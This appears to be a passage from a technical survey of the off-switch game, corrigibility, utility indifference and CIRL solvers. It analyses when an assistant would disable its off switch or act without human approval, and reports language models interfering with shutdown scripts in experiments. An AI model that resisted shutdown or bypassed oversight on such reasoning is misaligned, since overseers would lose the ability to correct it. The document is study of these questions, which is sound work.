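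Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted the same pattern for beliefs that follow a bell curve. The incentive, Δ, rises as the curve gets wider and falls as its mean moves away from zero. With a mean of 0.75, for example, a standard deviation of 2 gives a Δ of about 0.48, a standard deviation of 1 gives about 0.13, and a standard deviation of 0.25 gives about 0.0001.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated these curves from assumed beliefs, without training an agent or observing one near a switch. Their result is a theorem about a game in which each player moves at most once. They compare the game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, as an abstract model that stands in for many more complicated situations. The theorem establishes what an ideal assistant would do if it had this objective and this kind of belief, but it is not evidence that any training method produces such an assistant. Later papers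 have reworked the mathematics. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts the game so that Nature draws the value of U at the start. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, in a version where the human first communicates her preferences, the assistant still never disables the switch if she is fully rational.

### An assistant with no doubts

The last row of the table shows a tie. An assistant that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting, even for a perfectly rational human. To see what happens with other humans, suppose the assistant is certain that U equals some number u. There is nothing left to average over, so Δ = π(u)u − max(u, 0). Working this out separately for good and bad actions gives

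Δ = −u(1 − π(u)) if u ≥ 0

Δ = uπ(u) if u < 0

Neither expression can be positive. The first is what the assistant expects to lose because the human might stop a good action, and the second is what it expects to lose because she might allow a bad one. At best, deferring to her does as well as deciding alone, and only if she is certain to choose correctly or the action is worth exactly 0. Otherwise, the assistant does better by bypassing her when u is positive and switching itself off when u is negative.

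Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but their printed formula for this case has its two branches swapped, in both the 2016 preprint and the 2017 conference version. Suppose the action is certainly worth 10 and the human will allow it with probability 0.9. Waiting is worth 9 and acting is worth 10, so Δ is −1, but the printed formula gives +9. Because that formula can never give a negative number, it would imply that an assistant certain of the action's value never loses anything by deferring to a human, however erratic, which is the opposite of what they set out to prove.

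Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that an assistant that knows exactly what its user wants may still need an off switch, because the assistant and the user may know different things about the world. The assistant with the folder could be certain that she wants duplicates deleted and everything else kept, and still not know that this folder is the only copy. It would then know her preferences but be uncertain about U, so it would still have a reason to wait.

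### The switch as a source of information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their theorem as exactly analogous to an older one in decision theory, which holds that free information never has a negative expected value. Someone who can learn the result of a free experiment before choosing can expect to do at least as well as someone who has to choose now, and strictly better if the result might change the choice. Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the older theorem in two unpublished pages in the 1920s, Leonard Savage proved a form of it in 1954, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in a short note in 1967. The philosopher Brian Skyrms gives the proof and some of its history in *The Value of Knowledge*.

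The proof compares choosing before the facts are known with choosing afterward. In the folder example, the possibility of a duplicate contributes 0.8 × 10 = 8 to the value of deleting, and the possibility of an only copy contributes 0.2 × (−20) = −4. Switching off contributes 0 in both cases. An assistant that must choose now has to pick one option for both cases, so the best expected value is 8 − 4 = 4, from deleting. If the choice comes after the facts are known, the best option is to delete a duplicate and switch off for an only copy, which gives 8 + 0 = 8. Picking the best option in each case can never give a smaller total than picking one option for all of them. The difference is the value of the information, and here it equals Δ.

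In the pie example, the robot asked Alice a question and then acted on her answer. Here the human makes the final decision herself, but the calculation is the same because she chooses what the assistant would have chosen if it had known U. Skyrms points out that the theorem assumes the decision-maker will make good use of the result. In the off-switch game, that assumption applies to the human.

The theorem also assumes that investigating something does not change it. Skyrms illustrates a violation with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure it is, so it is already spent when they need it. The off-switch game satisfies this assumption because the human's approval does not change the action's value.

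Uncertainty alone would not make the assistant wait if it could learn nothing by waiting. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent that is unsure of its reward function but can never learn more about it behaves as if the average reward were the true one. The assistant with the folder would then treat deletion as worth 4 and go ahead. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that an agent has an incentive for oversight only if it is unsure how to evaluate the action and knows that the person's behaviour reveals something about how to evaluate it.

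Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point by comparing the human with lightning. A rational human will stop the deletion with probability 0.2, the probability that the folder is an only copy. If lightning trips the switch instead, with the same probability but regardless of what is in the folder, waiting is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. That is less than the 4 from acting immediately, so Δ is −0.8. The assistant is just as likely to be switched off as it was with the human, but it now has a reason to disable the switch.

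The general formula separates the two effects. When the action looks good on average, so that E[U] is at least 0,

Δ = Cov(π(U), U) − (1 − E[π(U)]) · E[U]

The last term is what the assistant would lose if shutdowns were just as frequent but happened at random. The covariance measures how closely the human's permission follows the value of the action. It is zero with lightning. With the rational human it is 4.8, so Δ = 4.8 − 0.8 = 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar formula for bell-shaped beliefs and use it to study humans who make mistakes.

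### Earlier attempts to make an agent indifferent

An older line of research tried to solve the problem without giving the agent anything to learn. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the term "corrigible" for a system that tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. They studied an agent with a shutdown button and two reward functions. One is the programmers' first, possibly flawed, description of the agent's normal task, and the other rewards shutting down. The agent takes an action, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. It should shut down if they press the button and otherwise do its normal task. It should also have no incentive to prevent or cause a press, and it should make sure that any other machines it builds obey the button too.

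The simplest design scores the agent on its normal task if nobody presses the shutdown button and on shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the agent expects to score 10 on its task. If it would score 2 for shutting down, it has a reason to keep people away from the button, and Soares and colleagues prove that it will accept some loss on its task to do so when the shutdown score is low enough. If it would score 15 for shutting down, it has a reason to get the button pressed. An agent that could not reach the button might even do deliberate harm so that the programmers would press it.

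To remove both incentives, Soares and colleagues adapted a method by Stuart Armstrong called utility indifference. It adds a correction to the agent's score whenever someone presses the button. For each first action a, the correction is

f(a) = E[normal reward | no press, a] − E[shutdown reward | press, a]

With this correction, the agent expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. It shuts down when someone presses it, and it will not give up any reward on its normal task to make a press more or less likely.

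Such an agent will not give up anything to keep the button working either. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machinery stop when someone presses the button would take a little extra effort. The shutdown reward penalises machinery that keeps running, but the correction cancels the expected penalty, however severe, so the agent skips the work.

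The correction also makes the agent plan as if nobody will ever press the button, which the agent can exploit. Suppose it will receive a reward of 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects a reward of 5. If it first builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent expects a reward of 10. It therefore builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin. Soares and colleagues concluded that none of the proposals they examined met all of their requirements.

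Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute the difference between the two results to the human. They regard the shutdown problem as essentially the lightning version of their game, in which the chance of a shutdown does not depend on whether the action is good. In *The Off Switch*, slides for a talk, Hadfield-Menell explains why no choice of fixed rewards can help. If being off has one fixed value and acting has another, leaving the decision to chance is worth a weighted average of the two, which cannot be higher than the larger value. The agent will therefore prefer either to resist or to switch itself off, unless the designer balances the values exactly, which makes it indifferent.

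An assistant in the off-switch game has a reason to keep its switch working. The assistant with the folder expects 8 with a working switch and at most 4 without one. If the switch were broken, the assistant would therefore be willing to give up anything less than 4 to repair it, while the indifferent agent would give up nothing.

Soares and colleagues had considered uncertainty about the reward function as a solution, and rejected it. In their example, programmers tell a system to maximise people's internal satisfaction, and expect to correct any alarming behaviour by telling it that they are dissatisfied. The system is uncertain about what satisfies people, so it investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist being turned off by people who wanted it to stop drugging them, because its observations can teach it which drug to use but not that satisfaction was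 the wrong goal.

The off-switch game rules this case out by defining U as what the action is really worth to the human. An assistant with a correct belief about how she uses the switch would take her reaching for it as evidence that drugging people is bad, whereas the system in Soares and colleagues' example would conclude only that someone was about to reduce total satisfaction.

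## Does it still accept being switched off when the human errs or the model is wrong?

The assistant with the folder waited because it expected the human to stop the deletion only when deleting would do harm. The result also assumed that the assistant's belief was sound, that the game lasted one round, that asking the human had no downside, and that she knew everything relevant. Critics have relaxed each of these assumptions and, in each case, found situations where the assistant does better by bypassing the human.

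### A human who sometimes presses the wrong button

Suppose the human chooses wrongly at rate e, whether the folder is a duplicate or the only copy. Deleting it is still worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e = 8 − 12e.

Deleting without asking is worth 4, so the assistant waits only if e is below one third. This limit falls quickly as the assistant becomes more confident that the folder is a duplicate. If that probability is 0.98, deleting is worth 9.4 and waiting is worth 9.8 − 10.2e, so the limit is about 4%. At 0.99 it is about 2%. A person who gets one choice in twenty wrong could therefore stop the original assistant, but not the two more confident ones.

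When she says no, either the folder is the only copy or she has made a mistake. At the limit, where e is one third, her objection lowers the probability that the folder is a duplicate from 0.8 to two-thirds, and the expected value of deleting it is 0. If e is higher, the assistant would still expect to gain from deleting the folder after she objects, so it has no reason to ask.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She allows an action worth U with probability

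π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

In this formula β measures how error-prone she is. At β = 0 she is perfectly rational, and at very large β she chooses at random. This is the reverse of the convention in the Boltzmann model described earlier. At β = 10 she would wrongly stop 27% of the harmless deletions but wrongly allow only 12% of the harmful ones. Waiting would be worth about 5.4 to the original assistant, still more than 4, and it would keep waiting until β reached about 19.

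For a bell-shaped belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they derived

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C),

where π′ is how steeply her permission rises with the value of the action, and C is the event that she overrides the assistant's best guess. The first term is the covariance from the earlier formula, rewritten to show how it depends on the assistant's uncertainty, and the second is again the cost of random overrides.

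"The Off-Switch Game" illustrates a negative Δ with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler can't judge whether it is doing it, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. The example also suggests the natural reply to the objection from human error, which is that an assistant sometimes ought to ignore the person. The formula correctly gives a negative Δ for the toddler, but it also does so whenever an assistant is confident and has a low opinion of its user's judgement, whether or not the assistant is right.

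Designers could try to keep the assistant's incentive to wait strong by making the assistant less sure than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated how this would affect the value of an assistant sold to unknown customers. The assistant produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian answer. Uncertainty beyond that strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

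Assuming a different pattern of human error does not restore the guarantee. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* covers every belief and every kind of irrationality, and shows that the assistant's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, the assistant leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. A system that learns a single estimate of those preferences, with no measure of uncertainty, may therefore disable the switch.

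### Listening without obeying

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives an example in which a small error rate is enough to make an AI act without asking. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes that the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she wants. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. Answers could be misleading that often if the communication line is noisy, or if the person lies or doesn't know what she wants.

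Neth uses the example to distinguish deferring from learning. If ε is 2%, deferring to Alice is worth about 39.7. Hearing her answer and then deciding is worth 40, the same as if Rob hadn't asked, because he will book the hotel whatever she says. In the original game, deferring and learning are worth the same only because the human is always right.

Neth accepts that Rob is behaving sensibly if its prior, its belief before Alice answers, is reasonable. An assistant with good evidence that someone has misspoken should take it into account. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers could rely on the assistant to defer even if they could not write down the right reward function. Once answers can mislead, whether the assistant defers depends on its prior, and the right prior is presumably as hard to specify as the right reward function. Neth applies this to Russell's example of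 a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A system confident enough in the plan would carry it out without asking.

Neth also questions whether an AI agent would value information. The theorem about free information assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can rationally refuse free evidence, because the evidence might mislead it. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so real systems will at best approximate it. An agent that recognises that its own updating is approximate may sometimes have reason to avoid learning.

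These arguments show that nothing guarantees deference, but they provide little information about how often it would fail. Neth responds that misleading signals are common and that a single failure could be irreversible.

### A wrong sign in the reward function

The assistant in Neth's example at least describes its own situation correctly, but *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) considers one whose programmers have made a mistake. The assistant can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth 2 − 52θ. The reward parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which, so the risky path is worth 2 or −50. The human recommends a path, and the assistant updates its belief about θ before deciding for itself. In one case out of ten, however, its reward function contains a sign error, so it calculates the value of the risky path as 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or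 54.

The faulty assistant is uncertain about θ and learns about it from her, exactly as the theory recommends. But the risky path looks better than the safe one at either value of θ, so nothing she says can change its choice. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average result is

0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × (−50) = −1.05.

Carey then adds a point along the risky path where the human can order a shutdown and tries several ways to make the order work.

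| Version of the game | What the faulty assistant does | Can the human come out ahead on average? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant decides whether to obey the order | Ignores it | No |
| Built-in code forces it to obey | Shuts down | Yes |
| The same code, but a detour avoids the point where she can give the order | Takes the detour | No |
| The code and the detour, plus a reward of 100 for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a correctly programmed assistant | No, the average is 0 |
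| Shutting down instead pays whatever carrying on would have paid, and the detour costs 0.01 | Goes to the shutdown point and obeys | Yes |
| The same, but the detour gains 0.01 | Takes the detour | No |

With the built-in code, the human can recommend the safe path and order a shutdown if the assistant takes the other one. A correctly programmed assistant then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. This fails when the detour is available because the faulty assistant allows for a small chance that the human will order a shutdown by mistake. The last two versions use the indifference method that Soares and colleagues examined, and whether it works here depends on a difference of 0.01 points.

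None of this contradicts the theorem, which assumes that the assistant's belief is correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed wrong models as a subject for future work. Carey objects that a shutdown button is meant for cases where the other safeguards have failed, so it should work even if the designers got the reward function or part of the prior wrong.

Checking an assistant's model against the human's behaviour helps with only some errors. Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that an assistant obey every order for a trial period, then keep obeying if its model had predicted the orders badly. Carey imagines an assistant that mistakes a good action and a bad one for the same action. It sees the human choose "that action" every time, concludes that its predictions are perfect, and afterwards always performs the bad one, so it never shuts down if shutting down was the good action.

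Carey calls instead for a small shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough for programmers to verify. Even if much of its other code is wrong, the system should have no incentive to remove or ignore the module and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks it is feasible to describe such a system within CIRL but does not describe one.

### More rounds, and questions that cost something

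The original game ends after one decision, so an assistant that shuts down gives up only the action the human has just rejected. In a longer game, it also gives up the value of anything it could do later. For example, suppose that over 100 rounds an assistant can delete an old folder, which is worth −1 to the human, or compress her photos, which is worth +1. It knows neither value. It proposes the deletion, and she tells it to switch off. It should comply if the game has only one round, but with 99 rounds left it does better to stay on, do nothing this round and propose compressing the photos in the next.

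A small change to the rules fixes this by letting her also answer "not that, but stay on". She then has no reason to order a shutdown while the assistant could still do something useful. The assistant can therefore infer from a shutdown order that nothing else it might propose is worth doing, so it has no reason to refuse.

The repair makes the human's task harder, however, because she now has to judge plans that run over many rounds, and people misjudge long plans more often than single actions. The assistant could ask about one small step at a time, but a plan with a hundred steps would then require a hundred questions. Garber, Subramani and colleagues point out in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that the main results of the off-switch game depend on free feedback. If questions are not free, the best assistant will sometimes act on a good guess instead of asking. Small steps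 can also be hard to judge. Someone asked to approve each packet of data that a program sends over the internet could approve them all and still have no idea what the program was doing.

These failures are milder than Carey's. The assistant that ignored the shutdown order paused and asked about something else instead of going on to delete the folder. An assistant that skips some questions may still stop when someone tells it to, and most people would prefer it to one that asked permission before picking up each mug. These examples give some reason to treat corrigibility as a matter of degree and to ask which departures from it are safe. But they are toy examples, and nobody has yet established which departures are safe. The milder behaviour also still depends on an accurate model of what the human wants.

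### When each player knows something the other doesn't

Even a perfectly rational human may lack information that the assistant has. Garber and colleagues give each player a private observation. In their File Deletion Game, the human's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code to delete some files. The code works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

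| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, she learns nothing about the code from its waiting. She faces an average of −1 on version 1.0 and says no, and an average of +2 on version 2.0 and says yes. The players average 1.

The human and the assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. The human can infer from the question that the code is modern, so she gives the right answer on either version. Legacy code sometimes fails, but they lose only 1 when it does. Their average payoff rises to 7/4, the best they can achieve. The assistant therefore acts without asking a rational human half the time, although both want the same thing.

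Telling the human everything relevant that the assistant knows restores her authority, because the assistant can then always wait without loss. If the assistant instead knows everything relevant that she knows, it never needs to wait. Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues found that giving her more information can make the assistant wait less. One variant of the game has three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code.

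| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that she can see only whether the version begins with 1 or 2. The best plan is for the assistant to always wait and for her to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. Now suppose she can see the full version number. If the assistant still always waited, she would allow the code on versions 1.1 and 2.0, and the average would be 7/6. The players can raise the average to 4/3 by running the code in every case except type B on version 1.0, where the payoff is −5. To refuse only in that case, she needs to know the code's type. She can tell if the assistant runs type A immediately and asks only about type B.

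The added information made a better plan possible, and this one required less waiting. In other examples, the better plan requires more waiting. Additional information never lowers the score of the best pair of policies, but it can increase or decrease deference.

Letting the assistant send messages can have the same effect. The longer version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives an example in which the assistant sees either a common situation or one of two rare ones. If it can't send messages, it should always wait. If it can send one of two messages, it can tell the human which rare situation it has seen and act alone in the common one. It then waits only 2% of the time if each rare situation has a probability of 1%. With three messages, it can report everything it sees and go back to always waiting. The payoffs as printed leave a tie, because an assistant with two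 messages could also score 9.75 by always waiting. Raising one of the payoffs by half breaks the tie in favour of acting alone, so the result stands.

Even if these policies earn the most reward for the human, Garber and colleagues argue that the reward function may leave out part of what she cares about, in which case an assistant that avoids shutdown to maximise it could be dangerous. They acknowledge that they do not know how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds on a one-round version of their game and adds a separate term for keeping the off switch working. The switch counts as working if the assistant ends up off when it waits and then receives an "off". This moves back towards what Carey wanted, a reason to preserve the switch that does not come from uncertainty about the task.

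### An assistant that has learned all it can

An assistant that keeps learning will also become more certain, and in the folder example the incentive to wait fell to zero as the assistant became certain. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* names this objection and gives its standard form.

Suppose an assistant has three candidate reward functions. It starts to act on the first, sees its programmers reach for the off switch, and concludes that the first is wrong. The other two are now equally likely. For illustration, suppose the assistant would score 10 by pursuing the right one, 0 by pursuing the wrong one, and 4 either way by compromising. If it shuts down, people would score 6 on their own, because they know what they want but are less capable. Guessing would score only 5 on average, so the assistant should let them switch it off.

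That list leaves out the option of avoiding being switched off, studying people until the assistant knows which function is right, and then pursuing that one, for a score of 10. The assistant has a reason to resist even before it learns the answer, as long as it can foresee that it will.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had anticipated this argument. In their game, the human's decision is the only source of information about the action, and they warned that an assistant with other sources might disable the switch, learn, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of other sources as a third condition for deference, along with well-calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human. Suppose the assistant in the folder example can be sure of the answer by comparing the files itself, which lowers the value of the outcome by 1. Bypassing the human and checking is worth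 8 − 1 = 7, which is less than waiting for a perfect human (8) but more than waiting for one who errs 20% of the time (5.6).

Making the right values impossible to learn would not keep the assistant deferring to people. Arbital points out that the assistant defers only because it believes that people act on the right values, and if they do, it can learn those values by watching them. If no observation could reveal the right values, people's decisions would carry no information about them, and the assistant would have no reason to defer.

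Russell answered the objection in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He argued that "do nothing and keep observing" is itself an action, so unless doing so is certain to be harmless, the assistant should propose it and give the human a chance to refuse, as with any other action. He also argued that the assistant could become certain of something terrible only if its prior had given the truth a probability of zero. He added that if the prior excluded the exact truth but included something 0.1% away from it, people would still get at least 99.9% of the value, probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

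Yudkowsky replied that an assistant stops learning when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which can happen well before it is certain. He thinks any learning rule that anyone can now write down would settle on something far from what people value. Even a perfect rule would not produce a machine that let people switch it off, though nobody would need to.

Astral Codex Ten says the disagreement is about whether the machine could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. That seems right, and it makes this objection similar to Carey's. If the prior includes the truth and the evidence is good enough, a fully informed assistant will override people mainly when they are mistaken, as in the example of the car with the toddler. If the prior excludes the truth, more learning makes the assistant more confident in the wrong answer, and its uncertainty disappears just as people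 most need to stop it. Russell's 99.9% figure also requires a prior known to contain a close match. Uncertainty can protect people while the assistant is still learning from them, but their safety afterwards depends on the prior, and the off-switch game provides no method for choosing one.

### Shutdown tests of trained systems

All of these results concern ideal agents. Recent experiments have given trained systems a chance to avoid shutdown, but they mostly don't test the effect of uncertainty about a person's goals. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), small neural networks play a "child" that can disable its supervising "mother", after which nothing interrupts its reward. In a simulation with a high reward for the child's own activity, every network trained in the conditions labelled STOP frequently switched the mother off. In the conditions based on correction,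 the probability of switching her off rounded to zero. The paper calculates that the child keeps her on only if the reward for care is at least about 82% of the reward for its own activity. The child knows what earns it reward, so the experiment tests the balance between two rewards. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which includes the off-switch game as a special case, an agent's incentive to ask for oversight also comes from rewards it has learned, not from built-in doubt about what the human wants.

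Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish published the best-known test of language models in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026). The models answered a series of questions, fetching each one with a command. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), they learned partway through that the next use of the command would run a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that most of the results for twelve of the models could equally count as evidence against widespread resistance.

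The cause is also in dispute. In 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined whether the models were trying to preserve themselves or had received ambiguous instructions. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) made a small model choose between KEEP and STOP in invented scenarios. The paper cautions that choosing KEEP does not show that a model has a goal of self-preservation.

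Whatever the explanation, a model that sabotages the shutdown script does not refute the off-switch theorem. The theorem describes an agent that maximises a particular person's reward, has a belief about what that reward is, and expects her to use the switch well. Nobody built these models to meet that description, and the researchers did not measure what the models believed about the value of finishing the task. The script also ran when a model asked for its next question, whether or not continuing was a good idea. That makes the shutdown closer to an accident than to a human decision, and even an ideal assistant can have a reason to avoid an accidental shutdown.

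A model that shuts down doesn't confirm the theorem either, since it may have learned to follow instructions or may gain nothing from finishing the remaining questions. To test the incentive itself, an experimenter would have to vary the probability the model assigns to an action being good and its estimate of the human's reliability, then check whether how often it waits changes as the theory predicts. In the original folder example, the theory predicts that the model will stop asking when it learns that its user gets more than a third of such decisions wrong.

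## Can assistance games be solved efficiently?

The off-switch game ends after one decision, so a few lines of algebra solve it. Helping someone through a whole task takes many decisions, and the best policy is much harder to compute. The assistant has to plan for what it might come to believe, and what it should believe after each human action depends on the human's whole policy.

A plan for such an assistant consists of an action to take now and a further plan for each action the human might take next. If each player has three actions, there are 3 plans for one step, 3 × 3³ = 81 for two steps, and 3 × 81³, or about 1.6 million, for three. An algorithm can discard plans that are not the best under any belief, but the number left can still grow very quickly.

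The human's choice of policy makes the problem circular. In the soup-or-salad kitchen, what the assistant could infer from a chopped tomato depended on its model of the cook. A cook who wants to inform the assistant will choose her policy based on how it will interpret her actions, but it should interpret those actions based on her policy. Fisac and colleagues describe the result as an infinite hierarchy in which the assistant has a belief about her goal, she has a belief about that belief, and so on.

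### What the 2016 reduction achieved

A decentralised POMDP is a game in which several players share a reward but see different things. Solving these games is NEXP-complete, and general algorithms take time doubly exponential in the size of the problem. One reason is that each player builds up a private history. If two players each privately see one of two things at every step, after ten steps there are 2¹⁰ × 2¹⁰, or about a million, combinations of histories to plan for.

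Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that CIRL avoids this growth. Both players see everything except θ, which only the human knows and which never changes. Their proof uses an imaginary coordinator who instructs both players without knowing θ. The coordinator's problem is a POMDP with only |S| × |Θ| hidden states, however long the game lasts, so it is exponentially easier than the general problem.

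The coordinator's POMDP is still hard to solve. POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves all of them quickly. The coordinator also has a huge number of actions. Because it doesn't know θ, it has to give the human a rule that covers every possible θ, such as "make tomatoes if you want soup, and wait if you want a sandwich". There are |Aᴴ|^|Θ| such rules, and each can be paired with any of the assistant's |Aᴬ| actions. If each player has four actions and there are ten recipes, the coordinator has 4¹⁰ × 4, or about 4.2 million, options at every step.

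### A faster update

Most of those rules are absurd, such as making tomatoes only when she wants a sandwich. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to skip them. Their method builds on value iteration, a standard algorithm that starts at the end of the game and works backwards. By the time it evaluates a plan σ that starts now, it has already worked out what every later plan is worth. The human knows θ, so if she also knows how the assistant will respond to each of her actions, her best action is simply the one with the highest value. The algorithm can look it up:

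V_σ(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ · max over aᴴ of Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴬ) · V_σ(aᴴ)(s′, θ)

Here aᴬ is the first action in the plan, σ(aᴴ) is the plan that the assistant follows after seeing aᴴ, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The search now covers only the assistant's |Aᴬ| actions, and Malik and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is still optimal. The change also allows for human error, whereas the 2016 reduction assumes that the person never makes a mistake. Replacing the maximum with an average over the actions a Boltzmann-rational person would take gives the best assistant for that person.

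Malik and colleagues tested the method in another simulated kitchen. Each recipe calls for certain amounts of each ingredient, and at every step each player prepares one unit of an ingredient or does nothing. Both players score 1 if they make the dish the human wants. With two ingredients, and so three actions per player, the computing times were as follows.

| Recipes | Coordinator's options per step | Standard update | Faster update |
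|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | Out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | 729 | Out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | 2,187 | Out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

Adding ingredients slowed both methods more than adding recipes did, because it gives the assistant more actions. With three ingredients, the standard update had not finished after two hours, while the faster one took five seconds. For larger games, Malik and colleagues added their faster update to approximate solvers, which handled seven ingredients with two recipes. One of the games they solved had about 10 billion states. In a second test, the players took turns steering a Mars rover around a five-by-five grid with four rocks, moving up to two steps at a time. The faster method solved this game within two hours, but the other methods ran out of memory.

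The gain is very large, but a kitchen with seven ingredients and two recipes is still a small problem. With four ingredients and four recipes, the approximate solver averaged only 0.63 out of 1 within its sample limit, compared with 0.43 for the standard version. Later researchers have given up exact solutions so they can tackle larger problems. Laidlaw and colleagues train a network to predict the human's goal and next action, then plan by tree search. Others use language models to estimate the belief.

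### Agreeing on what an action means

Solving larger games let Malik and colleagues study how the players behaved. In one game, the human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes). The assistant starts with the meat, which both dishes need. An expert in the IRL sense chooses at random among the ingredients that suit her dish, which often leaves the assistant unsure which dish she wants. In the optimal solution, she makes tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. When she does nothing, the assistant can infer that she wants a sandwich, because she would have made tomatoes for soup. In games with three ingredients, the optimal pair always made the right dish, while the IRL pair failed up to half the time.

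She could send the same message by making bread for a sandwich instead of waiting, as long as the assistant expected her to. Fisac and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a person asks for a red or a blue object by pressing a red or a blue button. It seems natural for the red button to mean the red object, but the opposite code works equally well if both players use it. A solver chooses one code for both players, but it cannot make a real person adopt it. Fisac and colleagues note that people tend to settle on whichever convention stands out, and suggest that assistants will need to take this into account.

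Their own solution assumes that the human is Boltzmann-rational and looks for a fixed point, where her policy and the way it is interpreted fit each other. In ChefWorld with four recipes, this pair made the right dish 97% of the time when β was 5 (a higher β means a more rational human), compared with 46% for IRL. When β was 1, the figures were 29% and 24%, because interpreting her actions as teaching helps little when they are mostly random.

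### Two shapes and one block

Finding such a fixed point for a whole game takes a lot of computation. In July 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac showed that in some games one extra round of mutual reasoning is enough. In their example, a human and an assistant are building one of two shapes out of four blocks and have already put one block on top of another. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The human places the third block and the assistant places the fourth. Each correct block adds a point to their shared score, and each incorrect one subtracts a point.

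Suppose the human wants the low shape, but the assistant initially gives it a probability of only 0.2. An IRL assistant assumes that she builds as if she were alone. If she wanted the low shape, she would have to place her block at the side. If she wanted the tall one, she could start with either block, so she would choose the side with probability 1/2. When she places a block at the side, the probability of the low shape therefore rises to

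(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1/2) = 1/3.

The assistant still assigns the tall shape a higher probability, so it puts the last block on top and completes that shape. If she puts her block on top instead, that probability rises to 1 and the assistant completes the tall shape with a block at the side, so she gets the wrong shape whatever she does.

If the prior probability of the low shape is b, the block at the side raises it to 2b/(1 + b), which is above one half only if b is above one third. Assuming she is more rational does not help, because the calculation already assumes she never makes a mistake. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this assistant incorrigible in the short term, because nothing she can do will correct it.

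Now suppose she anticipates how the IRL assistant will interpret her. She imagines an assistant that usually takes the better action but sometimes slips, following the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. After a block at the side, it would add another at the side with probability 0.34. After a block on top, it would add another on top with probability 0.12. These are her expected scores:

| She wants | If she builds at the side | If she builds on top |
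|---|---|---|
| The low shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| The tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

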